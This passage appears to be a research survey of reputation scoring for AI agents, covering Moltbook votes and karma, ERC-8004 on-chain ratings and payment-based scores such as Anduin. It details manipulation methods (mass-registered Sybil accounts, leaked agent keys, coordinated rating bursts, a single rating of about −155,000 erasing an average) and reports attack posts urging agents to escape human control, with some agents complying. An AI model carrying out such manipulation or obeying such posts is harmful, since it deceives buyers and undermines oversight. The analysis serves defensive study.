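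### Votes in the first forty days

Zerhoudi and colleagues, a group at the University of Passau, collected posts and comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| Share without any upvote | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Mean upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Total upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Downvotes on Moltbook posts came to 0.6 per cent of upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of votes on Reddit. With so few downvotes, readers can hardly tell from a score whether a contribution was bad or just went unnoticed. The Beta formula would not solve this problem. An automatic classifier labelled some content toxic, manipulative or malicious, and the ten accounts that wrote the most of it received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Their combined Beta score would be 0.997,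 slightly higher than the 0.995 for all posts and comments together.

The votes also had little to do with what agents wrote. The correlation between a post's length in words and its upvotes was *r* = 0.063, so length explains about 0.4 per cent of the variation. The correlation between having a link and upvotes was 0.018. Only the number of comments had a noticeable correlation, at 0.317. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to visibility, because a post with early upvotes appears higher in the feed, attracts comments, and so gets more upvotes. They cite a randomised experiment on a human platform in which one upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely.

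The data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that votes on Moltbook carry no signal. Length is a crude measure of quality, and votes could reward good short posts without correlating with length. More importantly, many of the posts were never meant for readers. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) examined 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days and found that 62.8 per cent were automated cryptocurrency messages. Most of them claimed new tokens, which a program outside Moltbook credited to the agent that posted the message. Only 8.2 per cent of these messages got a comment, compared with 61.3 per cent of posts in ordinary language.

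The Passau sample has the same problem. Token-claiming messages made up 64 per cent of posts in the largest community, which held 63 per cent of all posts, so they accounted for at least two in five posts in the sample. The finding that 53.9 per cent of posts had no upvote is therefore weaker evidence of how agents judge each other's writing than it seems.

About 80 per cent of posts with comments also had an upvote, compared with about 23 per cent of posts without comments, so an upvote was at least a sign that other agents had noticed a post. These percentages come from Zerhoudi and colleagues' own totals, and are inconsistent with their other claim that commenting and upvoting were completely decoupled.

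### Karma without posts

Karma was extremely concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents have the same amount and 1 if one agent has everything, was above 0.93. The median agent had 1 point and the mean was 29. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts.

Those four posts cannot explain the total. No post in the sample had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four could have earned at most 31,432. The rest must have come from comments, from posts the site later deleted, or from some source other than votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues assume the last explanation and call such accounts "externally allocated", but the data do not rule out the other two.

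*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, and interprets this as evidence that agents prefer to follow peers with a proven record. The Passau figure is 0.001. A few accounts with very high karma can greatly change such a correlation, which may explain the difference. Even the higher figure would not show that karma measures reliability, since agents that often appear at the top of the feed would gain both votes and followers.

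A buyer looking for a translator could learn little from karma. It does not record whether an agent has ever completed a job, and because it is a total rather than a share, an agent can accumulate it just by being very active.

### Did agents ignore the advice to upvote?

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the shortage of votes to the site's instructions. The skill file, which agents use as a reference, recommended upvoting good posts, but the checklist did not mention voting. The researchers claim that agents ignored the advice until voting became a step in the checklist.

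To test this, they recovered 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and identified six changes. They compared agents' behaviour in the seven days before and after each change, though only four days of data followed the last one.

| Date (2026) | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Checklist every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts with a comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
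| 8 February | Caps on what agents may do in their first 24 hours | Actions on first day: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | Such posts per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes public; looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction to upvote | Comments with an upvote: 4.4% to 4.8%; posts with an upvote: 62.5% to 60.9% |

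Only the last change concerns voting, and it gives the claim little support. The share of comments with an upvote rose by 0.4 percentage points, while the share of posts with one fell by 1.6 points. If the checklist had led agents to start voting, the share of posts with an upvote should have risen, especially since the number of new posts per day fell by almost half, leaving fewer posts to vote on.

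The comparison also has design weaknesses. The new checklist changed several other things, including a request not to post merely because time had passed and an instruction to answer replies first. Its date is uncertain because the archive captured it only on 5 March. The preceding week includes the upheaval that followed the 25 February change. Recent comments had less time to collect votes, which could hide a real effect.

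Agents were voting long before the new checklist. Nearly all of the 3.2 million upvotes on posts came before it, and in the week before the change more than 60 per cent of posts had at least one. It is unclear whether the data cover a dedicated voting step. The results section of the Passau study places an instruction to upvote in the early March checklist, but according to its discussion section, voting got its own step in rewrites after the data ended.

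The ban on cryptocurrency promotion is a further difficulty. Zerhoudi and colleagues count it as a hard constraint, but it was a sentence in the skill file, which also contained the advice to upvote. If this sentence caused the 83 per cent fall in such posts, agents do sometimes follow instructions outside the checklist. There is some evidence that something else caused the fall, since cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent.

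The success of the caps on new agents does not show how agents treat advice, because a server can enforce a cap whether or not an agent pays attention to it. The caps are much better evidence that limits on the number of actions work.

A convincing test would run identical agents on the site and give only half of them a checklist with a voting step. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for other questions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week with the same checklist, and varied the personality file, the language model or the operating rules. Contributions averaged 9 words from an agent instructed to speak rarely and 261 from one instructed to explain. Each personality had only one agent, and the experiment measured wording and topics rather than votes. Still, the results suggest that owners'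 instructions matter a good deal, so the site's checklist is unlikely to be the only cause of agents' behavior.

If the Passau explanation is right, more votes would not necessarily make the scores more informative. The operator could fill the site with upvotes by changing a line in the checklist, and those votes would reflect that line as much as any judgement about the posts.

### How many people stood behind the votes

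In February, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz published an investigation of the site, *Hacking Moltbook*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) relays its main figures. About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each, and nothing stopped a script from registering accounts in bulk. Nagli also reported that a single agent had registered some 500,000 accounts, a third of the total.

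Creating an account took one request. If all the accounts could vote, an owner with the average 88 agents could have given a post 88 upvotes, about 37 times the mean in the Passau sample. De Marzo and colleagues found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12 per cent of those registered, ever posted or commented. The others could still do harm, because an account can vote without posting anything.

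Votes from the first days are doubtful even where the accounts were genuine. As Wilson and colleagues note, the site leaked about 1.5 million of the secret keys that agents use to identify themselves, and anyone who holds an agent's key can act in its name. According to Nagli, outsiders could also write to the site's database, which put votes and karma from that period in doubt. This was a failure of technical trust, because the site could no longer show that a vote came from the agent named on it. The scores would have been unreliable even if every agent had voted honestly.

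Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, because 99.99 per cent of the 106,916 X accounts in their sample were each linked to only one agent. But one person could have opened several X accounts to claim several agents. About 71 per cent of the accounts had a default picture and no description, and the median account had no followers. These might be accounts opened for that purpose, or they might belong to people who rarely use X.

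Other records show agents sharing an X account. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, and in its data the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion all have the same X account as their owner. This could be an error in the site's records, but if so, those records are also poor evidence against bot farms.

### Accounts that acted together

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked for coordinated accounts among the 27,269 agents in a public archive of the site's first nine days. They flagged 3,734 agents, or 13.7 per cent, for having similar names, being active at the same times or posting identical text. One group of names consisted of 141 numbered variants of the same name. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same token-claiming message 2,411 times.

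The identical messages are strong evidence of a shared operator, or at least a shared script. Similar activity times are weaker evidence, because agents on Moltbook follow a common schedule and their owners may live in the same time zone. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity on the site peaked during North American and European business hours.

Mukherjee and colleagues studied bursts of activity, which they defined as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 bursts, which involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes on average. They matched each post that had a burst with others from the same community and a similar time. In the first five days, the posts with bursts received 506 per cent more comments and upvotes than the matched posts. Excluding accounts linked to the platform, the difference was 365 per cent.

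These figures do not show that coordination made posts popular. Some of the difference follows from the definition of a burst, which requires at least five interactions, while a matched post may have none. A burst can also happen without coordination. Half of all first comments in the Passau sample arrived within about a minute, so a post that interests many agents could easily attract five of them in ten minutes. Mukherjee and colleagues tried six combinations of group size and time window, and the difference ranged from 352 per cent to the headline figure of 506 per cent. They describe their labels as weak and the result as an association, not a causal effect.

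### Scores larger than the active population

The scores may be the clearest sign of manipulation. In Zhang and colleagues' data, four posts have between 585,886 and 730,718 upvotes, and all four urge agents to throw off human control or use similar rhetoric. Only 27,269 agents appear in the data, so the top post had about 27 upvotes per agent. If each account could vote only once, nearly half of the 1.5 million registered accounts would have had to upvote it.

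*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identifies the four accounts that commented most in the site's early days. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 per cent of the total. Three of them also wrote posts with more than half a million upvotes. Accounts that comment on this scale are automated, and whoever ran them probably also arranged the votes.

The votes could have come from mass-registered accounts, from outsiders with access to the database or from a flaw in the voting system. Zhang and colleagues mention a post titled "The Scoreboard is Fake", which described a flaw that let simultaneous requests distort the vote count. The available data do not show which of these methods the attackers used.

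The four posts together had 2.77 million upvotes, equal to 88 per cent of the total for all posts in the Passau sample. Yet no post in that sample has more than 7,858. The site must have deleted the four posts or corrected their scores before the Passau group recorded them, or else the group's collection missed them.

The four posts affect one of Zhang and colleagues' main findings, that posts containing attacks scored six times as high as normal posts on average (309.3 against 51.3). They detected 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. Even if each attack was in a separate post, the four posts would account for more than half of all the points that attack posts received. Without them, the mean would be at most about 136, or 2.6 times the mean for normal posts. So the finding shows that somebody could push such posts to the top of the ranking, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary agents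 preferred them.

### Did voting resist anything?

Some evidence suggests that votes made unwanted posts less visible. The message that 136 accounts posted 2,411 times had an average score of 1.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts. A feed sorted by score would have placed it near the bottom even if nobody had downvoted it.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the early scores were so inflated. A score of 1.3 looks much less like rejection next to the mean of 2.4 upvotes in the Passau sample. Also, a low reputation score can change the behavior only of those who lose something by it. These accounts did not need votes, and their owners lost nothing from a low score, because the program that credited the tokens read the posts directly.

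The operator, rather than the voters, removed most of this material. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, collected posts on 9 February and again a week later. Between the two collections, the site deleted 57,093 posts, 86.8 per cent of which contained typical spam keywords. Of the posts from 9 February, 89 per cent disappeared. Discussion did not recover after the cleanup. Posts from the first eleven days had received an average of 31.7 comments, but those from the week after the spam wave averaged 1.7.

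Agents sometimes resisted attacks in their replies. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5 per cent of responses to attack posts as defensive, such as warnings to others, and 4.9 per cent as compliant. In another 17 per cent, agents discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. Comments as well as votes can draw attention to a post, so even a critical discussion might have helped an attacker.

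Votes could also lift useful material, as they were supposed to. The most discussed post in Mukherjee and colleagues' data, with a score of 6,761, warned agents that skill files are unsigned and that one of them stole passwords and keys. However, the post's author is one of the ten agents that the data link to a single X account.

### The new owner and later data

Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to Wilson and colleagues. By May the site reported more than 200,000 "human-verified" agents, compared with the 2.8 million registrations it had displayed in February. The new figure excludes most of the mass registrations, but if verification still consists of an email and a post on X, it counts accounts rather than people.

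The site had added a second check before the sale. From 25 February, the skill file included an instruction for agents to solve a mathematical puzzle before a new post became public. The puzzle could stop a crude script or a person posting by hand, but it does little to prevent a Sybil attack, because an agent can solve it under every name its owner registers.

After the change, the share of posts waiting for verification rose from 28.7 to 66.8 per cent, and the share the site marked as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent. The looser rules on following took effect at the same time and may have contributed. The date the check began is also uncertain, because 60 per cent of posts from the week before already had the status "verified".

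In October 2026, De Marzo and colleagues still considered it impossible to confirm how autonomous the agents were. Their data run to 6 October and include 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90 per cent, with only a few dozen new agents becoming active each day.

Spam still made it hard to use comments as a sign of quality. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with comments. These were only 0.8 per cent of all posts, but they held about half of the stored comments.

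Downvotes were even rarer than in the Passau sample, at 0.31 per cent of 13.5 million votes. Among posts with at least one comment, 86 per cent had at least one upvote, close to the 80 per cent implied by the Passau totals. A post with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. The pattern held for authors with low, medium and high karma, so differences in reputation do not explain it.

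The later data allow only a rough check of the claim about the checklist. Posts averaged about 3.2 upvotes over the whole eight months, compared with 2.4 in the first forty days. That increase is modest, given that the instruction to upvote applied for most of the eight months. Ayan found that by March, daily posts had shifted from token-claiming messages towards ordinary language, which alone could have raised the average even if agents were no more willing to vote.

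## An open registry where anyone can rate an agent: ERC-8004

Moltbook kept its votes in one company's database, which outsiders could write to in the site's first days. ERC-8004, a standard for rating agents, keeps ratings on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold and update together. No single party controls the ledger, and nobody can secretly change or delete an old rating. Anyone can also check which account gave a rating, but accounts are still easy to create.

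De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. According to Singh's (2026) developer's guide to the standard, its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two blockchains that run the same kind of programs at lower fees.

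### The three registries

Each registry is a *smart contract*, a program on the blockchain that applies the same rules to everyone who uses it.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token, a digital certificate of ownership that the owner can sell. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and services. Registration costs only *gas*, the fee for processing an entry. When an agent gets a new owner, the registry clears its payment address but keeps its ratings, which are tied to its number. Someone planning a betrayal could therefore buy an agent with a good reputation instead of building one.

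The Reputation Registry holds the feedback. Quicknode, a company that provides access to blockchains, documents what a reviewer submits:

- the agent's number
- a value, which can be negative, and its number of decimal places
- two tags in free text, meant to describe what the value measures, such as "uptime"
- the address of the service under review
- a link to a file with details, and a *hash*, a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes to the file.

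The contract also records the reviewer's account. The file can contain a comment, a task number or proof of payment, but the contract checks none of these. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, though it stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply.

Many of the fields can be empty. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 80 given to agent 14645 on Ethereum the day after the launch. Its comment reads, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." Quicknode also lists a rating of 84 for the same agent, written 34 minutes later, which praises the helpfulness of its feedback. Neither rating has a tag or any evidence of a task or payment, and the first comment does not seem to be about the agent.

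The registry accepts ratings from any account except the agent's owner and its operators (accounts the owner has authorised to manage it). But the contract does not check who controls an account, so an owner can open another one and rate the agent from there.

An early draft by De Rossi and colleagues required an agent to authorise each client's feedback when accepting the task. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction. Authorisation prevented strangers from suppressing a seller's score, but it could not prevent inflation, because a seller could authorise its own accounts. It also gave sellers some control over who could criticise them, which is a reason to drop it. The limit on scores had no such drawback, and removing it allowed an attack that needs only one rating.

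The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. In Ethereum's draft, the agent's owner names a validator, which records a result from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job with a deposit at stake, or check a cryptographic proof or an attestation from secure hardware. This would be much better evidence than a stranger's comment, but the owner chooses the validator, so the buyer still has to decide whether to trust it. Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the registry as not yet meaningfully populated, so there was little to evaluate in early 2026.

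### What the registries contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues collected every entry made up to 13 May 2026 in the identity and reputation registries on the three blockchains. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
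| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

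Most of the 173,473 registered agents were not functioning services. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a registration file. Nearly all agents on BSC had one, but the files were often copies, and one description of a trading agent accounted for about 49,000 registrations. Between 3 and 15 per cent of agents had a valid file and a service. Xiong and colleagues describe these as having a live endpoint, an address at which the agent can be reached, but they checked only that the file listed a service, so the share that would respond may be lower.

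Mass registration is not necessarily a sign of manipulation. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform for agents, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate accounts. The ratings are harder to explain, because 11,800 of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, and it is unclear what reviewers based their ratings on.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that buyers can trust when others may try to manipulate it:

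1. *Commensurability*: all ratings in the score measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. *Robustness*: a minority of false ratings cannot move the score at will.
3. *Groundedness*: each rating reflects a real interaction between reviewer and agent.
4. *Economic soundness*: manipulating the score costs more than it brings in.

They tested the simplest score a buyer could use, the average of all an agent's ratings, and concluded that it meets none of the four criteria.

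### Milliseconds, dollars and stars

Ratings in the registry can't be compared on a single scale because it accepts any kind of number. In the examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of 560 dollars are both recorded as 560. Averaging counts them the same way, although a higher response time is worse and higher revenue is better. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were tagged "revenues".

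The standard lets buyers average only the ratings with a particular tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, while the top quarter are 86 or higher. Some reviewers evidently rated out of 5 and others out of 100. If a satisfied customer gave an agent 4 out of 5, that 4 would severely lower an average of ratings out of 100.

This freedom is deliberate, so that developers can record whatever they find useful. However, buyers cannot calculate a meaningful score from the registry without knowing each reviewer's habits.

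### What one false rating can do

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the average to *τ*. One more rating *v* makes the new average (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *τ* gives the rating the attacker needs:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000 (0 − 1,552 × 99.9). The contract accepts any whole number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so no realistic number of honest ratings protects an agent from this attack. A single rating can also inflate an average. For example, a rating of 130 would raise an agent with four ratings averaging 80 to an average of 90.

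If the contract limited values to the range from 0 to 100, the attacker would need several ratings. With *k* ratings of 100, the average becomes (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*). To reach *τ*, the attacker needs

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*),

rounded up. For the agent with four ratings averaging 80, this is 4 × 10/10, or four ratings of 100. They would cost about one cent on Base, where rated agents have 4.3 ratings on average.

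The limit would protect high scores less well, because a false zero is much further from a good average than a false 100. If an agent has four ratings of 95, one zero lowers its average to 76, and it would then need seven ratings of 100 to return to 90. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 zeros, which would cost 46 cents at the Base price.

Attackers would not need new accounts for this, because the registry lets the same account rate an agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

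### Mean and median

The median is the middle value when the ratings are in order, so an extreme rating has no more effect than any other rating on the same side. A rating of −155,000 would barely change the median of 1,552 ratings. But enough false ratings of 100 can still raise the median of an agent with four honest ratings of 80.

| False ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
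| 1 | 84 | 80 |
| 3 | 88.6 | 80 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 91.1 | 100 |

With three false ratings, the median is still correct. With five, the median is the attacker's rating, while the mean still partly reflects the honest ratings. So the median is better only as long as most ratings are honest. That is doubtful on Base or BSC, where reviewers flagged as coordinated wrote more than 90 per cent of the ratings.

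Neither method accounts for how many ratings an agent has. A newcomer with a single rating of 100 outranks the agent with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. The Beta formula would avoid this by starting every agent in the middle of the scale.

### Ratings without receipts

Reviewers who gave no evidence of a payment or task may have had some and left it out, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had made payments. Agents can pay each other through x402, a protocol for buying access to a web service with a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses, and these reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

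This test can overcount paying customers because it includes raters who paid anyone, not just the agent under review. It can also miss real users, who may have paid from a different account or in some other way. A service that checks whether agents are online doesn't have to buy anything. The result is strong evidence that few ratings came from customers paying through x402, but it does not show that the rest are invented.

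A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that registered agents rarely rate each other. Most feedback comes from ordinary accounts, which a person or a program, including an AI agent, can control with a private key. Because reviewers are rarely registered agents, a buyer usually cannot look up a reviewer's own reputation in the registry.

### The price of a better score

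The median agent could reach a score of 90 with one rating of 100, which costs $0.0027 on Base. At that price, all 122,798 ratings on Base would have cost about $330.

Xiong and colleagues compare this cost with what agents on Base earned through x402. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74. These totals exclude payments into shared accounts and all payments through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the job is done, so some agents earned more than the totals show.

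The ratio still exaggerates what an attacker could gain, because $0.70 is an agent's income from all its customers, not the extra income from a better score. Even so, for the median agent, a false rating would pay for itself if it raised income by just 0.4 per cent.

Evidence that buyers consider these scores is missing. The study did not examine whether manipulation changed anyone's choice of agent or caused losses. If buyers ignore the scores, an attacker who wants customers has no reason to spend even a quarter of a cent on manipulating them.

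### Does a shared funder mean a shared owner?

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing the first payment each reviewer's account received. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay for gas, so somebody has to send it the first coins. The researchers grouped reviewers whose money came from the same original account, including across blockchains, and in this way flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BSC and 90.6 per cent on Base.

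But unrelated people can have the same first funder. A cryptocurrency exchange often sends its customers' withdrawals from a few accounts, and a platform might pay its new users' first fees. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, which removes some platforms. But exchanges usually pay from ordinary accounts, and the study describes no step that excludes these. Many of the flagged reviewers could therefore be strangers.

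The few ratings with claimed proof of payment add to this doubt. On Base, reviewers supplied such proof for 770 ratings, and the method flagged 713 of them, or 92.6 per cent, the same rate as for ratings without any evidence. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers can enter whatever they like as proof. But for 669 of the 770 ratings, the payment listed matches a real transaction, and in all but one of these cases the money went to the escrow account of a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol. At least 600 flagged ratings must therefore refer to real payments.

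Some of these reviewers may have been genuine customers who happened to share a source of funds. Others may have been buying from themselves or citing someone else's payment. The study does not distinguish between these cases, so its percentages are poor estimates of how many reviewers were dishonest.

The method can also miss coordinated accounts. In one case on Base, 80 accounts each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. The accounts had received their first coins through a smart contract, so the funding test excludes them. The researchers linked them only by tracing who operated the contract.

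Reviewers' behaviour is often better evidence than their funding. On BSC, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, or 74 per cent of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of these ratings were exactly 70, and the group wrote 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Even if a few of the 20 were independent, ordinary customers are unlikely to have produced this pattern.

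Coordinated ratings can still be honest. For agents that had both flagged and other ratings, Xiong and colleagues calculated how much the flagged ones had changed the average. They raised it by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC and by only 0.2 on Base. The increase on Ethereum was larger for agents that listed a service (15.9 points), as one would expect if sellers were inflating their scores to attract customers.

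On Base, by contrast, the method flagged ratings of nearly all kinds of agents, including those without a registration file, and many of the common tags concern trust and risk. Some of the groups might be automated services that assess every agent from several accounts. A buyer could find such an assessment useful but should count it as a single opinion.

### Who is supposed to filter the ratings?

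The designers never presented the average of all ratings as a trustworthy score. Ethereum's draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. It says the standard's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format. The designers expect others to build reputation systems that decide which reviewers to trust. The contract also requires anyone requesting a summary to name the reviewers to include. A comment in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, a software library for the standard, says this requirement is meant to prevent Sybil attacks and spam.

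This works well against the most dramatic attack, because a rating of −155,000 has no effect on a buyer who leaves the attacker's account off the list. But the buyer then needs a list of trustworthy reviewers, which the standard does not provide. Such a list serves the same purpose as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) is an example of a filter built on top of the registry. The project keeps a set of trusted reviewers, who qualify by following its format. It may cap or ignore feedback in any other format, or move the rated agent to a lower tier. A rival might trigger that demotion on purpose unless it applies only to feedback from trusted reviewers.

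Filters of this kind may work well for the projects that build them, but a buyer's agent that meets an unknown seller would first have to decide whose filter to trust. Xiong and colleagues argue that the wider system of reviewer reputations that the designers expected does not exist yet. Filtering also cannot supply missing information. After the researchers removed the flagged ratings on Base, only about 3,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had any left.

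The name "Trustless Agents" may have raised expectations that ERC-8004 was not designed to meet. During the public discussion of the standard, one developer objected that it was "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints". The objection underrates the public record of ratings, but it fairly describes what a buyer can rely on without further work.

### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the study after receiving its comments. They make six recommendations:

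1. Define one standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from directories.
2. Give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and have the contract reject values outside the range. One tag should be reserved for an overall rating.
3. Replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the highest and lowest ratings. Limit each reviewer's contribution, and give more weight to scores based on many separate reviewers with evidence.
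4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least count ratings with and without such evidence separately.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example through a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them.
6. Limit influence per principal instead of per account. Accounts with the same funding or verified identity would share one limit, and the ban on rating one's own agent would cover every account in the owner's group.

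Limiting ratings to a fixed range would be the easiest improvement, and would stop attacks that use a single extreme value. Nuwa, a modified copy of the registry software, already limits ratings to 0 to 100. Helixa, another project, ignores the plain average and calculates its own score. But such changes protect only buyers who use these projects.

Taking the median rating would do little without a limit on each principal's influence, because an attacker can cheaply supply most of an agent's ratings. Grouping accounts by their source of funds is a questionable way to apply that limit. Thousands of honest customers of one exchange might have to share one reviewer's influence, while an attacker with several sources of funds could avoid the limit. Verified identities would be more accurate, but somebody would have to verify them, and the designers wanted a registry without a gatekeeper.

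Later proposals add other kinds of evidence. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* builds on the identity registry and proposes five types of security check and a risk score from 0 to 100 for each agent. These checks could help a buyer avoid unsafe software, but they don't make customer ratings more reliable. In September 2026, Singh still described ERC-8004 as a standard with the same three registries.

Requiring proof of payment would change the economics of manipulating ratings more than the other proposals. A rival would have to buy from a seller before it could lower the seller's score, and the seller would keep the money. Inflating a score would be cheaper, because a seller who buys from itself through another account loses only the fees. A rating system based on payments therefore has to make those fees high enough to deter self-purchases, or find a way to discount purchases between accounts with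 the same owner.

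## Ratings computed from what buyers have paid: Anduin and AgentValve

With x402, a seller that buys from itself may not even pay the fees. A company called a facilitator records each signed payment on the blockchain and usually covers the fee, so the seller can keep sending the same money between its own accounts.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21.2 per cent of the payments, which made up 54 per cent of the total value, an account paid itself or the money stayed within a closed group of accounts. Another 63.8 per cent of payments took place within clusters of accounts that were linked, mainly by a common source of funds, but not completely closed. The remaining 15 per cent went to a recipient with no identified link to the payer.

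Shared funding can link accounts that belong to strangers, as in the ERC-8004 data. But even when Ling and colleagues left out every cluster that rested on a single kind of evidence, 72 per cent of payments were between accounts in the same cluster. In one cluster, 337 accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. It received $415,765 and sent 98 per cent of that back to the account that had funded the 337, for a net cost of $6,917. This could be deliberate inflation or the internal bookkeeping of a company that manages wallets for real customers, and the blockchain does not show which.

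Services have a motive to inflate their number of payments, because public rankings sort by it. A plain count or total of payments is therefore a poor reputation score. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) describes an alternative, TraceRank, which weights each payment by its size, its date and the payer's reputation. That reputation comes from outside sources such as a trading record. Payments from accounts with no reputation add nothing, however many there are. But somebody has to decide which outside sources count, much as EigenTrust's operator has to choose the pre-trusted peers.

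### Paths that start with the buyer

Payments can also be the basis for personal scores, which start from each buyer's own past dealings. In *Bazaar* (2011), Post, Shah and Mislove designed a system that does this for sites like eBay, where they found 350 auctions openly selling positive feedback for 1 to 99 cents. Bazaar links two users by the value of their successful trades. Before a sale, it flags the transaction if the price exceeds the trust these links provide between buyer and seller, directly or through other users. In a simulation on 90 days of British eBay data, it flagged £164,000 worth of auctions that later received negative feedback, and rarely flagged honest trades.

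*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that pay through x402. Unlike Bazaar, it uses only payments, with no feedback. It finds other buyers who have paid the same providers as a given buyer, then checks which other providers they have paid.

Like the *maximum-flow* rule for ratings, Anduin treats each relationship between a buyer and a provider as a pipe with limited capacity. The capacity is the amount the buyer paid that provider in the past 90 days. A new provider's score is the most that could flow to it from the buyer through all the pipes together.

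Suppose the publisher's agent has paid provider P $10. Another buyer, X, has paid P $4 and provider Z $20. The path from the publisher's agent to Z runs through P and X, and the payments along it are $10, $4 and $20. The smallest payment sets the path's capacity, so Z's score is 4. No money moves in this calculation. X's $20 payment to Z counts for only 4 because X has paid just $4 to a provider that the publisher's agent has also paid.

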